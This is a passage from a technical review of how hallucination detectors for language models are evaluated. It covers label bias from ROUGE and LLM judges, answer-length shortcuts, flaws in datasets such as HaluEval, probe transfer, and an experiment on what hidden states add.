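Long answers score poorly under this rule, even when they are correct. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The model replies "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", and the reference is "1813". The answer has twelve words and the reference has one, which also appears in the answer, so the score is 2/13, or 0.15, and the answer counts as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, every answer of six words or more fails at a threshold of 0.3. For example, "Fado is the national music of Portugal" scores at most 0.25.

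Scoring by word overlap can mark some wrong answers as correct. For example, a model might answer "23 episodes" when asked how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* has, while the reference is "24 episodes". Half of the words match, so the answer scores 0.5. It counts as correct if the rule is "at least 0.5" but not if it is "above 0.5", and published studies have used both. A synonym scores 0, as when a model answers "elevation" to a question about what topographic maps show and the reference is "relief".

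Several well-known detectors were first validated against such labels. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, list the labeling rules that earlier papers used. For example, Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore by marking answers correct if ROUGE-L was above 0.5, and separately by marking them correct if embedding similarity was above 0.9.

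### The same detectors under two labels

Janiak and colleagues measured how much the choice of correctness label changes detector scores. They instructed Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD as briefly as possible. They labelled every answer twice, once by ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and scored six detectors against both sets of labels. The table gives the AUROC of three of these detectors, first under ROUGE and then under the judge.

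| Model and questions | Perplexity | EigenScore | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ-Open | 0.709 → 0.700 | 0.816 → 0.686 | 0.778 → 0.742 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 0.703 → 0.687 | 0.720 → 0.638 | 0.707 → 0.705 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.733 → 0.789 | 0.752 → 0.734 | 0.769 → 0.832 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.852 → 0.584 | 0.873 → 0.669 | 0.836 → 0.729 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 0.516 → 0.500 | 0.803 → 0.648 | 0.784 → 0.701 |
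| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.843 → 0.627 | 0.775 → 0.652 | 0.726 → 0.707 |

The correctness label changes the detectors' ranking as well as their scores. On NQ-Open with Llama, EigenScore is the best of the three detectors under ROUGE and the worst under the judge. Semantic entropy is the most stable, and on TriviaQA with Llama it does better under the judge than under ROUGE.

The headline result from Janiak and colleagues is that detectors lose up to 45.9% of their performance. That figure is for perplexity on Mistral and NQ-Open, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. They divided the drop by the lower score, although another table in the same paper divides by the starting score, which would give 31% here. Neither percentage is very informative, because an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Perplexity's lead over chance shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

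Much of the gap comes from correct answers that ROUGE rejected. Mistral got 7.8% of the NQ-Open questions right by ROUGE and 39.0% by the judge. The two labels gave much closer results when the prompt included five examples with short answers and the model imitated them. Llama's accuracy on NQ-Open was then 28.1% by ROUGE and 29.2% by the judge, and perplexity's average AUROC over the three datasets was 0.78 under both.

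### The human check

To find out which label was more reliable, Janiak and colleagues had three people assess 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The judge's agreement with the human consensus was 0.723 and ROUGE's was 0.142. These figures seem to be Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Both methods had a recall of 0.957 for hallucinations, but the judge's precision was 0.736 and ROUGE's was 0.401.

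All of these numbers fit a sample of 200 answers with 70 hallucinations, where each method caught 67 of the 70. The judge would also have flagged 24 acceptable answers, and ROUGE would have flagged 100. ROUGE would therefore have agreed with the people on 97 of the 200 answers, which is very poor, though less dramatic than 0.142 suggests.

The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so this result doesn't estimate how often ROUGE is right in general. The sample can't consist entirely of such disagreements, although an appendix describes it that way. Each method missed only three hallucinations, so both must have flagged at least 64 of the same ones.

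The paper is also inconsistent about ROUGE's errors. Its discussion of the human study reports high precision and missed hallucinations, but its table and abstract report high recall and low precision. The table is almost certainly right, because a rule that rejects most of a model's answers will miss few of the false ones, but many of the answers it flags will be correct.

### Answer length as a detector

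If ROUGE marks long answers as incorrect, a detector can do well just by measuring length. Janiak and colleagues tested this by using the length of the single answer being checked as a detector. With ROUGE labels, its average AUROC was 0.79 for Llama and 0.91 for Mistral, higher than any of the six detectors. With the judge's labels, it was 0.64 for both models.

Most of answer length's success as a detector came from the label, but some of it was real. With the five examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers reached 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral under the judge. Semantic entropy reached 0.77 and 0.73 with the same number of samples, and EigenScore reached 0.75 and 0.69. Wrong answers may well be longer, for instance because a model that makes one error often adds others that are consistent with it. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89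 on Mistral, which probably explains why its score fell so much when the label changed.

In another experiment, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers. Under ROUGE, the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four, although repetition added no new claims. Repetition can change an answer's label because it lowers the ROUGE score. For example, "It was in 1813" scores 0.40 against the reference "1813" and passes the 0.3 threshold, but written twice it scores 0.22 and fails. After a few repetitions, only the shortest answers still count as correct, so the label is nearly a measure of length. The researchers do not name the detector they used, so the result is mainly evidence about ROUGE.

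*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across four models, four datasets and seven kinds of label. Answer length was competitive with proper detectors when labels were based on shared words or embeddings, but came last when LLM judges supplied the labels. The paper also collected four human ratings for each of 450 answers. The LLM judges agreed best with these ratings, followed by a variant of ROUGE-L that divides the number of shared words by the length of the reference alone. This variant does not penalise long answers, but it would score "Spain, Portugal or Italy" as fully correct when only one of those countries is the right answer.

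Testers can remove the influence of length by comparing right and wrong answers of similar length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) did this for questions with retrieved passages, and length alone then had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.53. In *U-Space* (2026), length alone reached 0.686, almost the same as a trained detector's 0.688, but fell to 0.524 once the researchers controlled for it. The same control lowered the score of the paper's own detector by only 0.018. This kind of control also removes any real connection between length and error, so the resulting score measures what a detector adds to a word count, which can be less than the detector's full value to a user.

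Other signals can also partly measure length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3 8B's solutions to maths problems. The count had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after a correction for length. The same paper found length to be the least portable signal it measured, so a length threshold that works for one set of questions may well fail on another.

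### Random errors and shared bias

Label errors that are unrelated to a detector's scores pull its AUROC towards 0.5. Let a be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. The derivation by Santilli and colleagues then simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC}-0.5=(a+b-1)\,(\text{true AUROC}-0.5)$$

If a and b are both 0.9, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 will have a measured AUROC of 0.74. The factor is the same for every detector, so their order stays the same if the test is large enough.

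In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) calculate that flipping labels at random with probability p multiplies AUROC's margin above 0.5 by 1 − 2p. This holds if half of the answers are wrong, but the loss is greater when errors are rarer. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and one label in ten is flipped. Nine right answers and nine wrong ones are then labelled "wrong", so half of the supposed hallucinations are correct answers, and a true AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.65.

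A bias that the label shares with the detector is worse, because it affects some detectors more than others. Take 100 answers, 50 short and 50 long, with half of each group wrong. Length carries no information here, so a detector that only measures length has a true AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the tester's rule marks every long answer wrong and labels the short ones correctly. That leaves 25 answers marked right, all of them short, and 75 marked wrong, of which 50 are long. The length detector ranks the long ones above every "right" answer and ties on the rest, for an AUROC of

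$$\frac{50}{75}\times 1+\frac{25}{75}\times\frac12=0.83$$

A perfect detector, which scores every truly wrong answer 1 and every truly right one 0, gets 0.83 under these labels, the same as a detector that only measures answer length.

The bias lowers the score of any detector that rates long answers as more likely to be correct. The length detector with its scores reversed would get 0.17. Perplexity's 0.852 on Mistral may mean that *low* perplexity predicted a hallucination label, because longer answers tended to have lower perplexity (a correlation of −0.42) and under ROUGE the "wrong" answers were mostly the long ones. Without reversal, such a detector would score below 0.5. None of the more than 200 AUROC values that Janiak and colleagues report is below 0.5, although many are very close to it, so they probably reversed any detector that scored worse than chance, as Li and colleagues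 did.

A researcher can also exploit the choice of label. Ielanskyi and colleagues chose the label that most favored each of 14 methods and counted how often that method finished in the top three. Perplexity did so 12.5% of the time under an average of several LLM judges and 44% of the time under its most favorable label. Answer length rose from 31% to 56%. They did this on purpose, but anyone who tries several thresholds and reports the best one is doing the same on a smaller scale.

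### When the judge is wrong

LLM judges also make mistakes, some of which depend on their instructions. Valjakka and colleagues labelled 900 answers by hand and compared their labels with those of seven judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. A judge told to check whether the reference supports the whole answer should reject the reply about *Pride and Prejudice*, because the reference, "1813", does not support the claim that Jane Austen wrote the novel. A judge told to look for contradictions and false details should accept it. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the second instruction brought the labels closer to the human ones and reduced the excess of false alarms. More capable judges did not necessarily show less of this bias.

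The first kind of judge penalises answers for adding true details, so it probably reintroduces some of ROUGE's bias against long answers. The standard for human labels also varies between studies. Valjakka and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if any specific detail was false. Santilli and colleagues' raters compared the answer only with the reference and were told to ignore their own knowledge, so they could mark an answer correct even if it included a false aside.

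A judge can be very accurate and still distort the result. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) checked GPT-5 mini against human labels for 1,853 TruthfulQA answers. The judge agreed with the human labels on 95.3% of them, but it marked 83 right answers wrong and only 4 wrong answers right. About half of the answers were wrong, so if the judge's errors were unrelated to the detector, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.77. The same error rates would distort the result more for a more accurate model. If the model were wrong only 10% of the time, more than four in ten of the judge's "wrong" labels would be on right answers, and the 0.80 would be measured as 0.67.

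Judge errors may also be related to the detector. The same paper warns that a probe trained on a judge's labels could learn the judge's quirks. Santilli and colleagues raise a similar concern about using one model as both the judge and part of the detector, since it may make the same mistakes in both roles.

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose computing AUROC separately under several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a detector's score was as high as 0.04, as large as many published differences between detectors. Averaging over four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten brought little further benefit. Averaging does not correct mistakes that all the judges share, such as accepting a reference answer that is wrong or out of date. For programming tasks, the tester can avoid judges by running the code against unit tests,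 though results on code may not carry over to factual questions.

### What to do with refusals

A model that replies "I don't know" makes no false claim, but it doesn't give the reference answer either. Janiak and colleagues count refusals as hallucinations, Li and colleagues drop them, and Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) count them as truthful in *CHORD*, a study of detectors that transfer from one model to another.

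These rules can produce very different scores from the same data. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 refusals, and a detector that measures disagreement between repeated answers separates the right from the wrong with an AUROC of 0.80. The model refuses in the same way each time, so the refusals get the lowest scores. Dropping them leaves the AUROC at 0.80, counting them as truthful raises it to 0.85, and counting them as hallucinations lowers it to 0.40.

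With examples in the prompt, Llama refused to answer 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, compared with 139 without examples. The 692 refusals made up 27% of the answers that Janiak and colleagues counted as hallucinations in this setting. Refusals are usually full sentences and the other answers were short, so length may have predicted hallucinations well on Llama partly because refusals were longer. Refusals cannot be the whole explanation, because Mistral refused only 117 of the same questions and average length still had an AUROC of 0.68.

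For a user who wants a warning about false statements, it makes more sense to drop refusals or count them as truthful than to count them as errors. An operator who wants to predict whether a customer will get an answer can reasonably count refusals as errors, but that tests something other than hallucination. Either way, readers need the number of refusals to compare studies.

### Why some papers still use ROUGE

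ROUGE remained in use after *The Illusion of Progress* came out. Two months later, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) presented a new detector in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* and marked an answer correct if its ROUGE-L was at least 0.5. They argue that ROUGE was suitable because the references and most of the answers were very short. In that case, ROUGE works much like a keyword check. For example, "Yuri Gagarin" scores 0.67 against the reference "Gagarin" and passes. They add that a single extra word can throw off embedding similarity, and that checking entailment would require another model. For long answers, they recommend a different label.

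This argument is fair for answers of one or two words, and Llama's results with short-answer examples support it. But the same examples did not close the gap on Mistral, where perplexity's score still fell from 0.78 with ROUGE labels to 0.64 with the judge's labels. A judge could easily have labeled a sample of the answers as a check.

Wang and colleagues' detector also beat the best competitor by only 0.002 or 0.003 in average AUROC on each of the three models they tested, so a slight bias in the labels could reverse the order. The detector measures how widely hidden states are spread across several sampled answers. Janiak and colleagues had tried a related measure of their own. With ROUGE labels, it was the best of their six detectors on NQ-Open for both models, scoring 0.825 and 0.925. With the judge's labels, it scored 0.632 and 0.678, and they reported it as a negative result.

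## Shortcuts in the test sets

Even with accurate labels, a test can be unfair if the wrong answers in the dataset also differ from the right ones in wording, source or topic, because a detector can score well by picking up that difference. This happens most easily when the dataset supplies the answers.

### Own answers and supplied answers

In the standard test, the model answers each question itself. Some datasets instead come with a right and a wrong answer to each question, written by people or by another model. The tester then gives the model the question and one of these answers, and records its hidden states as if the model had written the answer itself.

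Many sampling methods are at a disadvantage on supplied answers because they measure how much the model's own replies vary. If a model always says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, its semantic entropy is 0, whether the supplied answer is "Canberra" or "Sydney". When every question has one right and one wrong answer and both get the question's score, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, because the right answers have the same set of scores as the wrong ones. SelfCheckGPT is an exception because it could detect that the samples contradict "Sydney".

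Probes use a model's hidden states, which for a supplied answer contain information about its words, its length and how it ends. If one person wrote the right answers and another wrote the wrong ones, a probe can learn to tell the two writers apart. This doesn't help it detect hallucinations when the model writes every answer itself.

### How HaluEval and HaluBench were made

HaluEval is a widely used dataset with this weakness. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 questions and their right answers from HotpotQA and had ChatGPT write a wrong answer to each. The prompt asked for a plausible but false answer and described four ways to go wrong, such as misunderstanding the question or being too general. The false answer could be about five words longer than the right one. ChatGPT wrote two candidates for each question and then chose the more plausible one.

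In some of the resulting pairs, the right and wrong answers are easy to tell apart without knowing any facts. One question asks which city contains 750 Seventh Avenue and 101 Park Avenue. The right answer, "New York City", is three words long, while ChatGPT's wrong answer is a 13-word sentence that places both buildings in Albany. Other pairs are closer in length, such as "Conservative" and "Labour Party".

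*Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) describes HaluBench, a later collection from the company Patronus AI that combines the 10,000 HaluEval questions with 4,000 examples from four other datasets and 900 from RAGTruth. In the four other datasets, half of the answers are the originals and half are versions that GPT-4o altered to make them wrong. Only the RAGTruth examples, 6% of the total, are ordinary model responses. The GPT-4o versions differ as little as possible from the originals, so they should be harder to detect by style than HaluEval's wrong answers. Both datasets are reasonable for testing whether a judge can check an answer against a passage, but they are poor substitutes for a model's own errors.

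### The PARALLAX experiments

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that much of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from the way researchers built the datasets. They tested 22 detectors on six datasets, using Llama 3.3 70B for all of them and 11 other models for a few. A control that used only the text of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. Their own probe, DRIFT, which reads how hidden states change between upper layers, scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

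A drop like this is plausible, given where HaluEval's wrong answers came from. But the paper has several problems, starting with the control. As printed, it is the similarity between the word frequencies of the two answers in a pair:

$$s=\cos\bigl(\text{tfidf}(\text{wrong answer}),\ \text{tfidf}(\text{right answer})\bigr)$$

This gives one number per pair. If both answers get that number, the AUROC is 0.5. If the program compares each answer with the reference, the right answer always scores 1, and the AUROC should be close to 1.0 on any dataset with paired answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report 0.71 for MedHallu, a set of medical questions, which matches neither case. The calculation also needs the reference answer, which a detector doesn't have, so the result isn't evidence that a probe could have found the same difference. A proper control would train a classifier on the answer texts,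 with the same labels as the probe.

The paper also contains conflicting figures for several results.

| Result | AUROC | Conflicting AUROC in the same paper |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT on HaluEval, supplied answers | 0.96 | 0.91 and 0.64 |
| DRIFT on MedHallu | 0.55 | 0.89 and 0.40 |
| Text control on HaluBench | 0.77 | About 0.50 |
| Every detector on RAGTruth | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.39 (PRISM) and 0.78 (variance of hidden states across samples) |

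The 0.64 for DRIFT comes from an experiment on transfer between datasets, in which the researchers trained and tested this probe on HaluEval. If that is the right baseline, switching to the model's own answers lowered the score by only 0.02, to 0.62. The 0.62 is imprecise, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 HaluEval answers and held out a fifth for testing. With 100 test answers, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±0.11, though they don't report one for this result. The intervals they report for other results are about as narrow as the full datasets would produce, so they may have included answers from outside the held-out fifth when calculating them.

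The results for sampling methods are also hard to interpret because the paper describes the samples as random, but an appendix states that all text generation ran at temperature 0. At that temperature, the ten samples would be identical, and SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy and EigenScore would have no disagreement to measure. EigenScore's AUROC of 0.50 on four of the six datasets is what we would expect in that case.

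The main positive finding is on HaluBench, where DRIFT and SAPLMA reach 0.91 and average 0.88 across the 12 models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat HaluBench as "live-generated", meaning the model responded freely, but this contradicts Ravi and colleagues' description of how they built it. About two thirds of HaluBench is HaluEval, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu exclude from their conclusions because its answers are supplied. A random sample of 500 would contain about 336 HaluEval answers and 30 from RAGTruth. Even the RAGTruth responses came from older models, not Llama 3.3.

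The warning about HaluEval still holds despite these problems, because it follows from how the dataset was made. A high score on HaluEval is little evidence that a detector will work on a model's own answers. The experiments do not establish how much of a typical score comes from shortcuts. They also do not show that sampling methods fail or that trained probes succeed on freely written text.

### Near-perfect probes

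*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, June 2026) seems to show a large advantage for probes. The study tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 400 answers from each of four datasets. On HaluEval, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.997, while EigenScore and two measures of agreement between samples scored between 0.44 and 0.53.

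The dataset supplied the answers, but the sampling methods received only the question, so their AUROC had to be close to 0.5. Aiersilan points this out and attributes the low scores to the test rather than to the methods.

The probes may have detected which answers the passages supported, or just ChatGPT's writing. The study has no text-only baseline to distinguish these explanations. When Ravi and colleagues had GPT-4o check HaluEval answers against the same kind of passage, with written reasoning, it was right 87.9% of the time. Aiersilan's linear probes, trained on about 280 answers and using much smaller models compressed to 4 bits, were right 97% to 98% of the time. These models are unlikely to judge the facts that much better than GPT-4o, so the probes seem more likely to have relied on a cue specific to the dataset.

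Another result suggests a shortcut. Aiersilan measured how widely the model spread its attention at the last token of each answer. In the first layer, this measure alone had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94 on HaluEval. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But the first layer does very little to combine words into meanings, and a simple difference, such as whether the answer ends in a full stop, could have the same effect.

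Duplicate statements explain the AUROC of about 1.0 on Aiersilan's synthetic dataset. The dataset covers 30 capitals, 20 chemical elements, 20 books and 8 planets, with one true and one false statement for each fact. That makes 78 true statements, but the test used 200 true items, so many must be duplicates. A random split would put copies of the same statement in both the training and the test data.

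The two 2026 studies also disagree. For Llama 3.1 8B on supplied TruthfulQA answers, SAPLMA-style probes scored 0.91 in Aiersilan's study and 0.66 in *PARALLAX*. On HaluEval, *PARALLAX* reports 0.54 for SAPLMA with the larger Llama model. If the style of the answers reveals the label, SAPLMA should have detected that too, so the 0.54 may well be a mistake.

### Datasets that mix tasks

Shortcuts can also come from the questions. RAGTruth combines question answering, summarization and data-to-text writing, in which the model turns structured data into prose. For Llama 2 7B, annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the data-to-text responses, compared with 52% for question answering and 46% for summaries. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tests a rule that flags every data-to-text response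 and nothing else. The rule's AUROC was 0.71, about the same as the published results for SAPLMA (0.70) and a semantic entropy probe (0.71).

The researchers then ran several detectors on each task separately. One of them, ReDeEP, combines measures of how much the model attends to the supplied text and how much its stored knowledge influences the answer.

| Detector | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries | All tasks together |
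|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| SAPLMA | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| ReDeEP | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

Every detector did better on the combined dataset than on any of its parts, because recognising the task was enough to rank many responses correctly. A simple probe could identify the data-to-text prompts perfectly.

Mixing subjects can also hide a real signal. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested three scores that need no training. The hidden score, which LLM-Check uses, measures how widely the hidden states of an answer's tokens spread. Matrix entropy measures how evenly those states spread across directions, and the attention score measures how much each token attends to itself.

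The researchers wrote the supplied answers from a template to avoid differences in style, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They made an answer wrong by changing only the number. They also made irrelevant answers, incoherent answers that repeat themselves with different numbers, and answers that stop early. The table gives the AUROC for the most severe errors of each type on Llama 3.1 8B, using the best layer in each case.

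| Answers tested | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number, multiplication | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Wrong number, dates in history | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Wrong number, counting words | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Wrong number, all subjects | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Irrelevant, all subjects | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Incoherent, all subjects | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
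| Incomplete, all subjects | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The scores vary more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Suppose right and wrong answers score 1 and 2 in multiplication, and 5 and 6 in history. The AUROC is 1.0 within each subject but only 0.75 for the two together, because a wrong multiplication answer scores lower than a right history answer. The hidden and attention scores were also much better at finding irrelevant answers than false ones, so a dataset with many irrelevant answers would make them look like good detectors of falsehood.

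Yeats and colleagues largely removed the effect of subject by comparing each answer with six versions in which the number was slightly higher or lower. With all subjects mixed, the hidden score's AUROC for the smallest errors rose from 0.56 to 0.96. The method requires locating the answer in the text and knowing how to vary it, which is easy for numbers but harder for names. It may also work less well on a model's own errors, because a wrong number that the model generated itself could stand out from nearby numbers just as a right one does.

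### Long answers with a final result

A detector that is supposed to assess the reasoning in a long solution can use the final answer as a shortcut. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests for this. Force replaces the final answer in every solution with the correct one and leaves the reasoning unchanged. For example, a solution that calculates 12 × 3 as 38 now ends with 36 but is still labeled "wrong". Remove deletes the lines that announce the answer. A detector that assesses the reasoning should still be able to find the faulty solutions in both tests.

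The researchers applied the tests to seven black-box detectors, using ten solutions per question from each of five models. The questions covered maths, science, tracking objects and causal reasoning. Under Force, a version of semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.50 in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. This is hardly a fault, since the method is only meant to measure disagreement, and Force removes the disagreement between final answers. The results are more worrying for RACE, a detector designed to assess reasoning as well as answers. For Gemma 3 27B on the science questions, its AUROC was 0.59 under Remove but 0.24, far worse than chance, under Force.

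Zollicoffer and colleagues propose an alternative, TRACT, which combines surface features of the reasoning, such as hedging words, step length and the vocabulary that the solutions share. Its AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.84. The results were nearly the same under both tests, mostly because TRACT deletes the answer lines before it calculates anything. It does not check whether any step is valid, and several of its features depend on length, which can predict errors without any assessment of the reasoning.

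On unaltered solutions, TRACT averaged between 0.59 and 0.78, depending on the model. Combining it with the best of the other detectors raised the range to 0.75–0.88. The text of the reasoning and the agreement between answers therefore seem to provide partly different information, so a user who only wants to know whether the answer is right has good reason to use both.

### Transfer between datasets

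A detector that relies on the peculiarities of one dataset should do badly on another. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD with Llama 2 7B, logistic regression scored 0.51 and SAPLMA 0.55. The detectors used the layers and settings that had worked best on all of RAGTruth, where recognising the task was an advantage, so other layers might have transferred better.

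Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, got better results with models' own answers. They trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on PopQA and on HaluEval's questions, without HaluEval's passages or ChatGPT's answers. The three models each had 2 to 3 billion parameters.

To keep the probes from relying on the answer's wording, the researchers added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probes had to predict whether that word correctly described the answer. The table compares these probes with ordinary ones trained to predict correctness directly, and gives the range of AUROC across the three models.

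| Probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the added word | 0.69–0.76 | 0.68–0.74 | 0.57–0.68 |
| Without it | 0.62–0.77 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.54–0.64 |

The probes with the added word transferred better in five of six cases. Bhandari and colleagues credit the removal of shortcuts, but their design does not fully remove them. If 80% of long answers are wrong and 80% of short ones are right, a probe could predict agreement whenever a long answer is followed by "False" or a short one by "True", and it would be right 80% of the time without any information about truth. The two types of probe also read different tokens, as the researchers acknowledge, so the reason for the improvement is unclear. The transfer is still good evidence of a modest signal that is not tied to one dataset.

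Other studies suggest that transfer depends on how similar the tasks are. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well between five types of true and false statement, but failed to detect sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear. Training on all the types together worked well for each, so a probe's failure to transfer does not prove that the model lacks a general signal. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks mostly relied on different directions in the hidden states, and that transfer succeeded only where the directions were similar.

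Changing the prompt seems to matter less. In *HACK*, for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, probes trained under one prompt setting came within 5% of those trained under the setting used for the test.

The evidence on transfer between models is mixed. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that probes typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC when applied to another model's text, but *HACK* found that a probe was worse at detecting a model's errors when its training data wasn't specific to that model. The type of error may explain the difference. Many models can pick up signs that a name is invented, but *HACK* is partly about errors that a particular model makes even though it has the knowledge to answer correctly.

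*Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a separate model to read other models' answers. Its probes scored between 0.84 and 0.94 on HaluEval after training on other data. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's wrong answers on request, so these scores are weaker evidence than they appear to be that the probes detect ordinary errors.

### Controls for a sound test

To predict how well a detector will perform in use, a test should have the model write its own answers, with the prompts and settings that users will encounter. The tester should also train a text-only baseline on the same questions, answers and labels as the probe. This baseline is useful even when the model writes the answers, because refusals, certain topics and long replies can all be associated with errors. For a dataset with several tasks, the tester should report each task separately and include a rule that predicts errors from the task type alone.

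All answers to the same question belong in the same data split. Bhandari and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question for training, and splitting these at random would have put the same mistake in both the training and test data. They split the data by question instead, and kept at most one right and one wrong answer per test question.

The second dataset has to be independent of the first. The best cross-dataset result in *PARALLAX* was 0.73, for a probe trained on HaluEval and tested on HaluBench, but HaluBench contains HaluEval. The tester should also fix the layer, the settings and the direction of the score before looking at the new data. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend this for detectors without trained weights too. On Dolly, another dataset with supplied passages, ReDeEP scored 0.62 with settings tuned for Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned for RAGTruth.

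Each AUROC needs a confidence interval. When there are several answers per question, the tester should calculate the interval by resampling whole questions, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If half of the answers are wrong and each comes from a different question, an AUROC of 0.62 needs about 1,300 answers for an interval of ±0.03. The estimate is less certain when errors are rare. One model in *Grounding Probes* hallucinated in only 42 of 450 responses, and the paper warns that even the confidence interval it reports for that model may be too narrow.

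## Experiments on what internal access adds

Adding hidden states to a detector that already uses everything visible in the output usually improves it modestly, and the gain depends heavily on how good the output-only detector was. Someone deciding whether to run a model in-house to get at its activations needs to know the size of this gain, but studies that recommend hidden states mostly report how well a probe does on its own.

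### Why a probe's own score is not enough

A probe with an AUROC of 0.80 may only be measuring the model's uncertainty, which also affects the token probabilities. If a detector based on those probabilities already scores 0.80, adding the probe could change nothing. A weaker probe can improve the detector more if its scores are unrelated to the detector's, both among right answers and among wrong ones. For example, if all the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, adding such a probe with an AUROC of only 0.65 raises the detector's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.82.

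Other factors, such as the test-set shortcuts that Hussain and Kantarcioglu warn about, can also inflate a probe's score. The averages for each family of detectors in *OpenHalDet* don't isolate the effect of internal access either, because the best probes had labels and the text-only detectors had none.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measure the improvement directly:

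$$\Delta_H=\mathrm{AUROC}(S^*+H)-\mathrm{AUROC}(S^*)$$

Here S* is a detector that combines several kinds of output information, and S* + H is the same detector with hidden states added.

### The cybersecurity experiment

The experiments used Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two tasks. In the open recall task, the model reads the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and writes its identifier from one of two public catalogues, ATT&CK or CWE. A response counts as an error if it contains an identifier that does not exist. A real but incorrect identifier does not count as an error, so the task tests for invented identifiers rather than wrong answers in general. The other task uses multiple-choice questions from the CyberMetric dataset. In the recall task, 8% of Qwen's responses and 4% of Llama's were errors. In the multiple-choice task, 18% to 19% of answers were wrong.

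The output information came in five blocks:

| Block | Open recall | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Identifiers in the response | Chosen letter |
| Form | Length, layout, number and position of identifiers | Option lengths, shared words |
| Text | Full response | Text of the chosen option |
| Generation and sampling | Token probabilities, agreement between samples, stated confidence | Letter probabilities, agreement between samples |
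| Prompt | Prompt text and type of task | Question and all options |

The researchers combined the blocks by stacking. They trained a logistic regression on each block, then a second-stage logistic regression on the five resulting scores. To add hidden states, they trained a sixth classifier on those from a layer 70% of the way through the model and gave its score to the second stage as well. Both versions used the same five output scores and the same data splits, which kept all responses to a prompt together. They trained the second stage on scores for responses held out from first-stage training, because a classifier looks too accurate on its own training data.

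| Model and task | Output only | Hidden states only | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006–0.0028) |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014–0.0075) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189–0.0389) |
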